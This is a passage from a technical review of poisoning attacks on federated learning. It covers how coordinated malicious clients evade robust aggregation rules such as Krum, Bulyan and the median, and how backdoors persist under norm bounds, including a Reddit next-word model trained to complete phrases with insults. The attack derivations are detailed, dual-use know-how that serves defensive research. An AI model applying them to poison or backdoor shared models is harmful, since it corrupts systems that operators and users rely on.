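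Comparing updates with one another doesn't help the server either. The average squared distance is $2\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ between two honest updates and $(1+z^2)\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ between a poisoned update and an honest one. For any $z$ below 1, the poisoned update is closer on average to the honest updates than they are to each other.

Colluding attackers have a further advantage against Krum, which selects the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbors. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, Krum adds up 37 squared distances for each update. At $z = 1$, a poisoned update has 11 identical copies at distance zero and 26 honest neighbors at $2\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, for a total of $52\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. An honest update scores about $74\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, so Krum selects a poisoned one. The advantage disappears at a $z$ of about 1.36 in this idealized calculation.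 Real updates don't follow it exactly, since Krum still selected the poisoned update at 1.5 in the experiment on handwritten digits.

Honest deviations point in many directions and largely cancel when the server averages them. The mean of 39 honest deviations has a length of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{39}$, or $0.16\lVert\sigma\rVert$, and its direction changes from round to round. The attackers' 12 deviations are identical, so they add up. At $z = 1$ they move a plain average of 51 updates by $0.24\lVert\sigma\rVert$, shifting each parameter upward in every round.

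Such a shift does harm because honest clients often agree only weakly on which way a parameter should move. Suppose their updates lower it by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. An upward shift of half a standard deviation turns the decrease into an increase of 0.001.

### How much accuracy the shift costs

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much shift a model tolerates by having every client add it, with no defense in place. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% at half a standard deviation and to 77.8% at 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.6% to 28.4% at half a standard deviation and to 17.5% at 1.5, where random guessing gives 10%. Half a standard deviation is enough to ruin accuracy on CIFAR-10, the harder task, which helps explain why the attack works even when the attackers exceed the limit on $z$.

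With 20% of clients malicious and $z = 1$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 28% under the plain average, 45% under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative drops, since the original accuracy was only 59.6%. Under Krum, 5% of clients were enough for a drop of 33%. Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates, then averages only the values in that set closest to the median. The selection can strengthen the attack, because malicious clients who make up 24% of the total can become almost half of the selected set.

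The plain average does best because it dilutes the shift with the honest majority's updates. Baruch and colleagues don't recommend it, since a single client with a huge update can ruin the average. But their result means a robust rule can increase the damage from a small, coordinated shift.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the finding was "somehow a tautology", since the paper shows that defenses fail outside their designers' assumptions. The objection seems partly fair because Krum's guarantee, for example, requires that honest updates not scatter too widely. But the proof doesn't show whether a real network's updates meet that condition, and the experiments suggest that they often don't, even when the data is split at random.

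### Min-Max and Min-Sum: the longest step that still fits

The limit on $z$ depends only on the number of clients, so it can leave much of the available room unused. In a system with 50 clients, 10 of them compromised, the formula gives about 0.47 in the preprint's version and 0.25 in the corrected one, so the attackers stay much closer to the mean than honest clients do. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr let the attacker measure the room instead. The malicious update is the honest average plus a step of size $\gamma$ in a harmful direction $p$:

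$$\delta = \bar\Delta + \gamma\,p$$

The attacker fixes $p$ and looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies a constraint on distances. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert \delta - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the largest such sum for any honest update:

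$$\sum_i \lVert \delta - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The search raises $\gamma$ when the constraint holds and lowers it otherwise, halving the step each time. All compromised clients then send the same $\delta$.

Min-Sum has a simple geometric meaning. For any point, the sum of squared distances to $n$ updates equals $n$ times its squared distance from their mean, plus a constant. The constant is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving

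$$\lVert \delta - \bar\Delta \rVert \;\le\; \max_i \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta \rVert$$

Min-Sum lets the attacker go as far from the average as the most unusual honest client. This limit is at least the typical distance $\lVert\sigma\rVert$, so if $p$ follows the standard deviations, Min-Sum amounts to the shift of Baruch and colleagues with a $z$ of at least 1.

Whether Min-Max or Min-Sum is the looser constraint depends on how the honest updates are spread, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Max as looser. If the honest updates form two groups on opposite sides of their average, each at distance 1 from it, a step from the average perpendicular to the line between them can reach 1.73 under Min-Max but only 1 under Min-Sum. If one client's update is far from all the others, Min-Sum can allow the longer step.

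Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried moving the poisoned update in three directions: against the honest average, against the sign of each of its parameters, and along the negative standard deviations. In attacks tailored to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, moving along the negative standard deviations lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 and 16.3 for the other two directions. On handwritten digits under Krum, moving against the signs lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while moving against the average raised it by 4.7. The attacker can choose a direction in advance by simulating a small federated system on the compromised clients, and the ranking of the directions carried over to the full system.

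The table gives the attack impact, in percentage points, with 20% of clients compromised. The attackers know neither the other clients' updates nor the server's rule. Each cell lists the impact of the shift from Baruch and colleagues, then of Min-Max, then of Min-Sum. CIFAR-10 has 50 clients, MNIST has 100, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, has 80. FEMNIST has 3,400 clients, each holding one person's handwriting, and the server picks 60 of them per round.

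| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 18.1 / 13.7 / 30.2 | −17.7 / 61.1 / 61.0 | 9.4 / 0.7 / 25.3 | 0.2 / 1.1 / 8.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.7 / 31.7 / 30.4 | 1.7 / 19.8 / 16.4 | 3.3 / 15.0 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 79.5 / 61.4 |
| Bulyan | 30.0 / 40.6 / 41.1 | 8.4 / 28.0 / 30.3 | 6.7 / 5.1 / 7.7 | 20.5 / 18.7 / 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.4 / 38.7 / 27.9 | 1.9 / 26.8 / 14.6 | 5.1 / 8.9 / 8.5 | 14.4 / 24.7 / 25.2 |
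| Median | 19.7 / 34.1 / 39.5 | −1.6 / 13.4 / 12.6 | 1.8 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 19.8 / 16.6 |

The damage from the same attack varies widely with the defense and dataset. Min-Max leaves Multi-Krum with about 7% accuracy on FEMNIST, where the model reached 86.6% without an attack, but lowers the median's accuracy on MNIST by only 3.4 points. The small shift even raised Krum's accuracy on Purchase, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think happened because the added noise reduced overfitting. They averaged three runs per entry, with new random starts and data splits, and attribute one odd gap of 3.9 points to chance, so small differences in the table mean little.

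They also varied the compromised fraction from 5% to 24%, and impact rose with it for every rule. On Purchase, Min-Sum reduced Krum to random guessing with only 10% of the clients compromised. When the server picked only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients each round, the impact of Min-Max on the trimmed mean fell from 38.7 points to 6.5, because many rounds included few attackers.

### When honest clients agree too much

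*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum don't work in practical federated learning even when the server has no defense. Its explanation is that the step is too short. If $p$ points straight against the honest average, the malicious update is simply $-\lambda\bar\Delta$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert} - 1$$

When 20% of clients send this, the plain average becomes $(0.8 - 0.2\lambda)\,\bar\Delta$. The average reverses direction only if $\lambda$ exceeds 4, which requires $\gamma$ to be more than five times the length of $\bar\Delta$. The spread of the honest updates limits $\gamma$, so the attack can reverse training only if that spread is about five times the length of their average.

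Gradients from small batches of examples can easily be that noisy, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's clients mostly sent the gradient of a single batch. A client that trains for several passes before reporting sends a longer update that contains more of the common direction. *FedReview* makes this point about earlier tests, which generally used single gradients or very few training steps. The calculation covers only one direction and one rule, and an attacker can do harm without completely reversing training. But it does show that the quantity that matters is the size of the spread relative to the progress the honest clients make together.

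### Dissimilar data widens the acceptance region

Honest updates differ partly because each client trains on a random sample and partly because the clients' data really are different. The variances add:

$$\lVert\sigma\rVert^2 = \text{sampling noise} + \text{differences between clients}$$

If batch noise has variance 1 and differences between clients' data add variance 3, an honest update's typical distance from the mean doubles from 1 to 2, and so does the room for a poisoned update. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the differences. A server that filters updates by distance must therefore either accept a wider region or reject honest clients with unusual data. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks adapt to this spread automatically, because Min-Max takes its limit from the two honest updates furthest apart and Min-Sum from the honest update furthest from the average.

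Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested attacks on versions of MNIST and Purchase that they made artificially uneven, using the scheme from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. As they increased the unevenness from 0.1 to 0.9, the impact of every attack rose under both Multi-Krum and the median. On FEMNIST, where handwriting differs naturally from person to person, Multi-Krum failed almost completely.

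Krum on FEMNIST is an exception, losing only 1.1 points of accuracy to Min-Max and 8.0 to Min-Sum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that with such uneven data, the malicious update can land very far from the honest ones, where Krum easily discards it. An attacker who uses the widest gap between two honest updates as the limit can go too far when a few clients' updates differ much more than the rest. Krum's resistance comes with lower accuracy even without an attack, at 69.3% on FEMNIST compared with 86.6% for Multi-Krum.

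Semi-asynchronous training can also spread out honest updates, because the server doesn't wait for slow clients, so clients start from different versions of the shared model. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divided clothing images evenly among 60 clients and found their updates more scattered in one attack-free semi-asynchronous round than in ordinary training. Its attack uses this wider spread to keep poisoned models within a normal distance of the honest ones.

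*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences between clients as a proxy for what an attacker can do. It also introduces an attack that lowers accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with earlier attacks.

### What the attackers must know and share

Baruch and colleagues claim that their attack doesn't require seeing everyone's updates, and their algorithm takes only the compromised clients' values as input. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that they never say whether the 12 attackers in their experiments had more information than that. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr class the attack among those that need the honest updates, but when they tested it with and without those updates, it did only slightly less damage without them. Under the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 22.8 points with the honest updates and 19.4 without them.

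Min-Max and Min-Sum also work nearly as well when the attackers cannot see the other clients' honest updates. Under the same rule, Min-Max scored 41.6 points with those updates and 38.7 without them. The attackers can estimate the spread from the compromised clients' own honest updates, which are a sample of it, and 10 clients out of 50 are enough. The estimate should be worse when the attackers control very few clients, or clients with unusual data.

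*DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) also uses only compromised clients, but it doesn't fix the harmful direction in advance. The attackers pool the compromised clients' data and train a model on it to increase the model's error. They keep this model no farther from the average of those clients' models than the largest distance between any two of them. The attack lowered performance by up to 28% on medical images such as chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. But the attackers controlled 3 or 4 of the 10 clients, which would mean corrupting several hospitals at once.

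All of these attacks require the attackers to collude by pooling their updates, computing one poisoned update and sending identical copies. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, argue that this is unrealistic with many devices, since phones join and drop out unpredictably and the traffic between them may alert a firewall. They propose an attack in which malware infects many devices and each copy works alone. Each copy has no access to the server's rule or anyone else's update, and uses only its own device's data and the shared models the server sends out.

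Each infected client trains honestly and then moves its result by a step $\gamma$ in the opposite direction:

$$\delta_i = \phi_i - \gamma\,\frac{\phi_i}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert}$$

It estimates $\gamma$ from the history of the shared model. For each parameter, it takes the median change from one round to the next and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores extreme values. The length of the resulting vector is $\gamma$. Mouri and colleagues reason that, once training has settled, successive shared models are about as far apart as honest clients' models are from each other.

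In their notation, $\phi_i$ is the client's whole locally trained model rather than its change. Read literally, the formula shrinks all parameters toward zero. This would explain how the attackers push in the same direction without communicating. Their models all started from the shared model the server had just broadcast, so the models and their directions toward zero are nearly identical.

XFED's malicious clients don't need to communicate, but the attack still needs many of them. The main experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which Mouri and colleagues translate into 200,000 devices in a system of a million. Estimating $\gamma$ also requires a continuous history of the shared model, which a phone that the server picks in one round out of a hundred would not normally have.

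### Results against current defenses

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, target the boundary of the acceptance region. They sort mainstream defenses by whether their boundary is hard, soft or semi-soft, and argue that updates on the trusted side of any of these boundaries can still poison the model. Their attack derives a harmful update from the directions that optimization methods provide, then perturbs it repeatedly until it looks honest but still damages the shared model. They conclude from tests on standard data sets that the attack seriously threatens federated learning despite the many robust methods now available.

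The next table, from Mouri and colleagues' comparison, lists the attack impact in percentage points for XFED, Min-Max and Min-Sum, in that order, with 20% of clients malicious. SignGuard filters updates by the signs of their parameters. FLAME groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise. FLTrust computes a reference update from a small trusted data set on the server and filters out client updates that point in a different direction.

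| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 / 17.7 / 9.4 | 76.5 / 22.1 / 23.6 |
| Median | 12.2 / 11.4 / 12.5 | 26.1 / 20.5 / 19.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 / 13.6 / 11.0 | 51.2 / 16.0 / 17.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 / 9.1 / 10.3 | 21.9 / 20.6 / 18.2 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 / 25.2 / 12.7 | 28.4 / 16.1 / 16.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 / 34.1 / 14.9 | 67.5 / 28.4 / 28.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 / 8.3 / 8.2 | 8.8 / 7.7 / 6.9 |

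These figures aren't comparable with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's, which use the best accuracy of each run. Mouri and colleagues average over the last 10% of rounds, so a late collapse lowers their figures. In their results, Min-Max does some damage under the plain average, contrary to what *FedReview* found. XFED does far more damage. The plain average rejects nothing, so XFED's lead must come at least partly from a longer step or a better direction, not from stealth.

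Older rules such as the median and Multi-Krum hold up better against XFED on MNIST than the newer SignGuard and FLAME, which lose about as much as no defense. On CIFAR-10, every defense except FLTrust loses more than 20 points to XFED. FLTrust largely withstands all three attacks because it rejects any update that opposes the trusted one, even if that update's distance from the others is normal. Mouri and colleagues object that a server in federated learning should not hold client data. The server could buy or collect a small dataset instead, but it would have to resemble the clients' data, which is hardest to achieve when the clients differ a lot.

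The agreement among attackers can also expose them without any trusted data. Suppose 20% of 50 clients make the same shift of length $\lVert\sigma\rVert$. They add a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ times $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ along a single direction. If the honest deviations are mutually perpendicular, each of their directions holds only about 0.02 times $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer defense uses this difference. The server randomly samples parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and removes the updates furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, the best of the older rules lost up to 36.8 points to the strongest attack against it, while divide-and-conquer lost at most 6.1, even though one of the attacks was designed against it.

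On FEMNIST, its advantage was substantial only when the attackers didn't know the honest clients' updates. Groups of honest clients with similar data also send updates that point in similar directions on this dataset, which would make a coordinated attack harder to distinguish from them.

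## Backdoors and general sabotage under the same norm bound

Attacks that hide in the spread of honest updates need that spread to be wide. A norm bound limits only an update's length, regardless of the spread. The harm a short update can do depends on the attacker's goal, and for several years researchers disagreed about how much harm it could do through a backdoor.

### Sevens, airplanes and a disagreement

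Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on EMNIST, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people with roughly 100 images each. Each person is one client, and the server picks 30 clients per round. The attacker selects some of these writers and tries to make the model read their sevens as ones. The main experiments targeted 30 writers, who had about 300 sevens in total. Honest clients hold many sevens, and Sun and colleagues also let them hold correctly labeled images of the kind under attack, which earlier experiments had not done.

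To stay within the bound $M$ after boosting by a factor $\beta$, about 30 here, the malicious update can be at most $M/\beta$ long beforehand. The attacker therefore uses projected gradient descent. It trains its copy $w$ on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor images, and pulls it back toward the shared model $w_t$ whenever it has moved too far:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w_t + (w - w_t)\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\beta\,\lVert w - w_t\rVert}\right)$$

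It repeats both steps several times, then multiplies the result by $\beta$. Each round of training can repair some of the damage that the previous pull did to the backdoor. An attacker who shrinks the update only once, at the end, can't make these repairs.

With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the attack and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little random noise to each parameter helped. The number of attackers mattered as much as the bound. One attacker per round corresponds to 3.3% of clients being compromised, or about 113 of 3,383, and one every ten rounds corresponds to about 11 clients. Below 1%, the attack was considerably weaker, even with no defense. Sun and colleagues concluded, with some surprise, that limiting the length of updates does much to prevent the known backdoor attacks.

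Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered that the attacker should choose other targets. Their "edge-case" backdoors use inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in anyone's data. They labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck", sevens from old Swedish church records as "1", and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The honest clients' data contain none of these examples.

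Formally, a set of examples is a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it has probability $P_X(x) \le p$ for some small $p$ above zero. This definition alone excludes little, since any single photograph is improbable. Wang and colleagues therefore use the network's activations to estimate how typical an input is. They record the activations in the second-to-last layer for ordinary images, fit a Gaussian cluster to each class, and compute how likely a new image is under these clusters. The Swedish digits are far less likely than standard ones by this measure. Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$ because a server can more easily detect inputs from outside the data distribution.

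In their test on CIFAR-10, the server picked 10 of 200 clients per round and limited the norm of each update to 2, and one attacker took part every ten rounds. Training started from a model with 77.7% accuracy. Attackers who trained with projection planted the backdoor, with or without boosting. Even data poisoning worked against the norm bound, but the attack was weak when the attacker's training data contained too few airplane photographs or only airplane photographs.

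Wang and colleagues wrote in a summary of their paper that they "finally conclude the saga", but their experiment tested something different from Sun and colleagues'. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients keep training the model on correctly labelled sevens, while in Wang and colleagues' experiment only the attacker has photographs of Southwest planes.

### One set-up for both kinds of attack

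The 2023 version of *RoFL*, by Lycklama and colleagues at ETH Zurich, compares the two kinds of target. It calls a backdoor input prototypical if honest clients hold many similar ones, and a tail target if they hold few or none. The prototypical targets are ordinary sevens, which the attacker wants the model to read as ones, and the green cars used by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The tail targets are European-style sevens and Southwest planes, both taken from Wang and colleagues. The server picks 30 of 3,383 clients per round for the digits, and 40 of 100 for CIFAR-10, with unevenly divided data. One of the selected clients is malicious.

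A fixed bound becomes looser during training because honest updates shrink as the model converges. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the bound at $r$ times the median length of the clients' updates in the current round. The clients can report their own lengths, since the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half of them lie. At $r = 1.5$ the bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, and training was as fast as with no bound. Much tighter bounds (0.1 and 1.0) slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates too much.

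For general sabotage they ran projected gradient ascent, the error-increasing attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues, for 500 rounds and averaged accuracy over the last 20. The table compares the results with those for backdoors.

| Attack | Attacker present in one round, $r = 1.5$ | Attacker present in every round, $r = 1.5$ | Bound at which the attack starts to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor on prototypical inputs | fails | backdoor accuracy stays below 10% | about 15 times the median |
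| Backdoor on tail inputs | fails | backdoor accuracy reaches 50% after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 (CIFAR-10) | works at 1.5 times |
| General sabotage | not reported | attack impact under 6 points | about 30 times the median |

The multiples are easier to interpret as the distance one client moves the average. With 30 clients in a round, an update $r$ times as long as a typical honest one moves the average by $r/30$ of a typical honest update. That is 0.05 at $r = 1.5$, one half at 15 and a full update at 30. If the honest updates all have typical length, together they can move the model by at most one full update, and only when they agree completely. So general sabotage began to work on the digits roughly when one client could move the model as far as the honest clients could at most, while the tail backdoor needed a twentieth of that distance per round.

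### Why a backdoor needs less room

A backdoor seems to have several advantages over sabotage. It changes few of the model's outputs, honest clients may have no data that would undo it, it does not show up in an accuracy test, and small pushes toward it can add up over many rounds. The experiments support some of these advantages more strongly than others.

The number of outputs matters, and Wang and colleagues give a theorem that shows roughly how. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. If changing the backdoor inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ would fool the model, then, under certain conditions, a change to the weights $W$ of a single layer gives the same wrong labels on the unchanged inputs. The size of the change satisfies

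$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of backdoor inputs. The number $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's activations are across all examples, ordinary and backdoor, and it is small when some activations nearly duplicate combinations of others. Four times as many backdoor inputs double the limit.

The proof uses a weight change $\Delta$ that has no effect on ordinary inputs and the desired effect on backdoor ones. The activation of a single backdoor input has a part that resembles ordinary activations and a part, of length $d$, that does not. The change can act only on the second part, because acting on the first would also alter ordinary outputs. If the layer's output has to shift by $c$, the smallest possible change has size $c/d$. For $c = 1$, this is 0.5 when $d = 2$ but 10 when $d = 0.1$. An unusual input can therefore be mislabeled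 with a smaller weight change than one that resembles ordinary inputs.

The theorem requires the activations of all the examples to be linearly independent in some layer. That layer therefore needs at least as many units as there are examples, which is demanding because CIFAR-10 alone has 50,000 training images. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable weight change exists, not that an attacker can reach it under a norm bound while other clients are training. The experiments with several writers are more direct evidence that the size of the target matters. Sun and colleagues varied the number of targeted writers between 10 and 50 under a norm bound of 10, and the attack became harder as the number grew. They suggest this is because the model has to fit more exceptions and honest clients hold more images that correct it.

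But a small target is not enough on its own. Green cars are a tiny part of CIFAR-10, and Lycklama and colleagues easily stopped the backdoor that targeted them. The green cars are not isolated, because honest clients hold many pictures of cars, including some green ones, and their training keeps restoring the correct label.

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these examples rose from none to 50% to 90%, though it was still fairly strong at 50%. Because the total number of examples was fixed, a larger share for honest clients also left the attacker with fewer to train on, so the decline isn't entirely due to the honest clients' correct labels. Keeping the attacker's examples fixed would have separated the two effects.

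Lycklama and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They removed the norm bound and let an attacker act in only one round. The prototypical backdoor disappeared almost completely within a few rounds, but the tail backdoor on the digits lasted at least 200. They also used images of random noise as targets, which no honest client's data resembles. The model retained these even longer. With the norm bound back in place and the attacker present in every round, it learned the noise images almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

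They then made the common target rare by adding a small pixel pattern to the prototypical pictures, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and repeated the attack under the same bound. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 points on the digits and by 25 points on CIFAR-10. Rarity seems to explain the gain, since no honest client has pictures with this pattern. The test can't quite rule out the possibility that the attack improved because a fixed pattern is easy for a network to recognize. The smaller gain on CIFAR-10 also suggests that rarity alone doesn't guarantee quick success.

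The accuracy test cannot explain these results, because the server in these experiments doesn't run one, though it matters for servers that do, such as the one in the sandal experiment. Honest clients have a similar effect under a norm bound. When the model loses ordinary accuracy, its errors on their data increase, and their next updates push against the loss.

### How small pushes add up

A simple model connects these findings. Let $x_t$ be the distance that the shared model has moved toward the attacker's goal after $t$ rounds, measured in typical honest updates. In each round the attacker adds a push $a$, and the honest clients undo a fraction $b$ of the distance so far:

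$$x_{t+1} = (1-b)\,x_t + a$$

If the attacker keeps submitting poisoned updates, $x_t$ approaches $a/b$. On the digits, $a$ is at most 0.05 at $r = 1.5$. Suppose, for illustration, that honest clients undo 20% of $x_t$ per round for a prototypical target and 1% for a tail target. At $a = 0.05$, the prototypical backdoor levels off at 0.25, while the tail backdoor reaches 2.65 after 75 rounds and would approach 5. Raising the bound to 15 times the median makes $a$ ten times larger, so the prototypical backdoor levels off at 2.5. That is about as far as the tail backdoor gets in 75 rounds under the tight bound.

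The same fraction, $b$, determines how fast the backdoor fades after the attacker stops. Half of the backdoor is gone after about 3 rounds if $b$ is 20%, and after about 69 if $b$ is 1%. In this model, a single round under the bound achieves little, because one push of 0.05 doesn't get far toward either target.

General sabotage accumulates too, but updates from all the honest data counteract it, so $b$ is large. The attacker also has to move the model further, since it wants to spoil many answers at once. This account is simplified, because in real training $b$ changes as the model converges, and an attacker may be able to find directions that the honest clients' updates do not counteract. Several of the attacks on durability below use this idea.

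### Memorization and spare capacity

Tail backdoors exploit a model's need to memorize rare examples. Lycklama and colleagues draw on a theory by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Collections of photographs or text typically contain many small groups of similar examples, some with only one or two members. To do well on such groups, a model has to memorize the few examples it sees. It can't tell whether a lone example with a surprising label is a genuine rarity or a mistake, so it can memorize a Southwest plane labeled "truck" in the same way.

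The attacker hardly needs to manipulate the update. In the continuous attack on tail targets, data poisoning reached at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning, and about the same accuracy on noise images. The attacker follows the protocol but trains on bad data, so the norm bound removes little from the update. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no norm bound can prevent such an attack without also damaging the model's ability to learn from unusual honest clients.

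Wang and colleagues found that other defenses can exclude honest clients and lower accuracy on unusual images. They gave photographs of Southwest planes to the attacker and to ten honest clients, who labeled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven, and Multi-Krum did so only occasionally, when several of the honest ones took part in the same round. In a separate test, one honest client held 588 correctly labeled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker out but also rejected this client, and the model recognized WOW planes poorly. Adding noise to the aggregate weakened the backdoor but reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary images.

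If backdoors use spare capacity, smaller networks should be harder to attack. Sun and colleagues raised this as an open question, and Wang and colleagues tested it with image networks of different widths and text models of different sizes. The backdoor was easier to plant in the wide image network than in the narrow one. Text models were easy to attack with 100 or more dimensions and became progressively harder to attack below that. But the smaller models were also worse at their ordinary task, which is a serious drawback of reducing capacity as a defense.

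### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Only the tail backdoor works under a much tighter norm bound than general sabotage does. Against prototypical targets, all three attacks that Lycklama and colleagues adapted to the bound failed at 1.5 times the median. Prototypical backdoors start to work at about 15 times the median, which is closer to the threshold for general sabotage than to the one for tail backdoors. These thresholds are approximate, since they appear to come from a small set of tested multiples.

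The comparison of 15 with 30 is weaker than it looks, because backdoor accuracy is measured only on the attacker's chosen inputs, while attack impact is measured on the whole test set. An impact of 5 points, which Lycklama and colleagues treat as negligible, means 500 additional errors on a test set of 10,000 images, whereas a perfect backdoor on 100 photographs of airplanes means 100 errors. A backdoor reaches its own goal under a tighter bound than sabotage needs to cause an obvious loss, but it does not necessarily do more damage at a given bound.

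The sabotage threshold also depends on the attack. Lycklama and colleagues used only one untargeted attack, and another that coordinated its updates across rounds could succeed under a tighter bound than 30 times the median.

Controlling more clients helps the attacker even when the backdoor targets common inputs. With the bound at 1.5 times the median, a backdoor on ordinary sevens had a success rate near zero when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the clients in each round, but above 50% at 26.7%. For green cars, the attacker needed half of the clients to get above 50%. With that many attackers, boosting matters less, and data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning. The bound thus removes most of the advantage of writing the update directly over training on false data.

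The tail backdoor requires an attacker who participates repeatedly. If the server chooses clients at random, the attacker must control about 113 of the 3,383 digit clients to average one selected client per round. Lycklama and colleagues regard such frequent participation as unlikely in large deployments, where even 1% of clients may be hundreds of thousands of devices. Wang and colleagues varied the compromised fraction of all clients from 0.5% to 5% and found that rarer participation slows the attack but doesn't stop it if training goes on long enough. These positions are compatible, and which one matters depends on how long training lasts and how quickly the backdoor fades between the attacker's turns.

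### After the attacker leaves

An attacker with a few compromised phones may take part in 40 rounds of a 2,000-round training run. A backdoor matters only if it survives the honest training that follows. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured its lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker's last round before backdoor accuracy falls below 50%. In all their experiments, the server enforced the tightest norm bound that did not interfere with normal training.

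Their attack relies on the fact that a small number of parameters account for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker finds the top $k$ percent of parameters by size of change in the shared model's latest update, and trains the backdoor only through the remaining parameters, which honest clients rarely change. In terms of the simple model, the attacker chooses a direction in which $b$ is smaller. Excluding about 1% of the parameters lengthened the backdoor's lifespan, but excluding too many made the backdoor hard to learn.

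The main test used next-word prediction on posts from the website Reddit, with 8,000 clients and 10 per round. The backdoor makes the model complete phrases about groups of people with insults. With a three-word trigger, it lasted 78 rounds under the ordinary attack and 123 with *Neurotoxin*. With a single common word as the trigger, it lasted only 32 rounds under the ordinary attack and 122 with *Neurotoxin*. This fits the difference between prototypical and tail targets, since the honest clients' posts contain the single word very often. A phrase about roads in Athens, which is close to the edge-case examples of Wang and colleagues, lasted longer even without *Neurotoxin*.

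Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 clients per round, with the attacker contributing 150 of 300,000 updates, and the lifespan rose from 56 to 154 rounds. Adding random noise to the aggregate cut the improved attack's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. The improved backdoor loses proportionally more, probably because it sits in parameters that otherwise change little, where even a little noise is a large disturbance.

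Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, take a different route. Their attacker, in a method they call Anticipate, simulates the next $k$ rounds of training before sending anything. It starts from a candidate model $\theta_{\text{mal}}$, imitates the honest clients with its own clean data $D_c$, and obtains the shared models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ that would result. It then adjusts the candidate to minimize

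$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(D_b, \theta_i) + \mathcal{L}(D_c, \theta_i)\,\Big]$$

The first term is the error on the backdoor examples $D_b$ with the attacker's labels, and the second is the ordinary error. The attacker optimizes the model as it will be several rounds later, after other clients have updated it, instead of as it is immediately after the attacker's own update.

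Wen and colleagues let the attacker submit 100 of the 20,000 updates in CIFAR-10 training, at random points in the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. In one run, an attacker who planned for future rounds ended training with 60% backdoor accuracy, against 20% for one who considered only the current round. When the clients' data was uneven, the averages over five runs and the rounds after the last attack were 73.8% and 47.6%. On Reddit they were 31.3% and 11.0%. Planning further ahead planted the backdoor faster, but the backdoor lasted best when the attacker planned nine rounds ahead, and less well with eleven.

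This is compatible with the finding by Lycklama and colleagues that the same method fails under a tight bound. The CIFAR-10 backdoor of Wen and colleagues uses a pixel pattern, and such patterns behave like tail targets. Their server also picked only 10 clients per round, so a malicious update made up a tenth of the average rather than a fortieth. Neither experiment shows that a tight bound fails when the target is common and the attacker has little weight.

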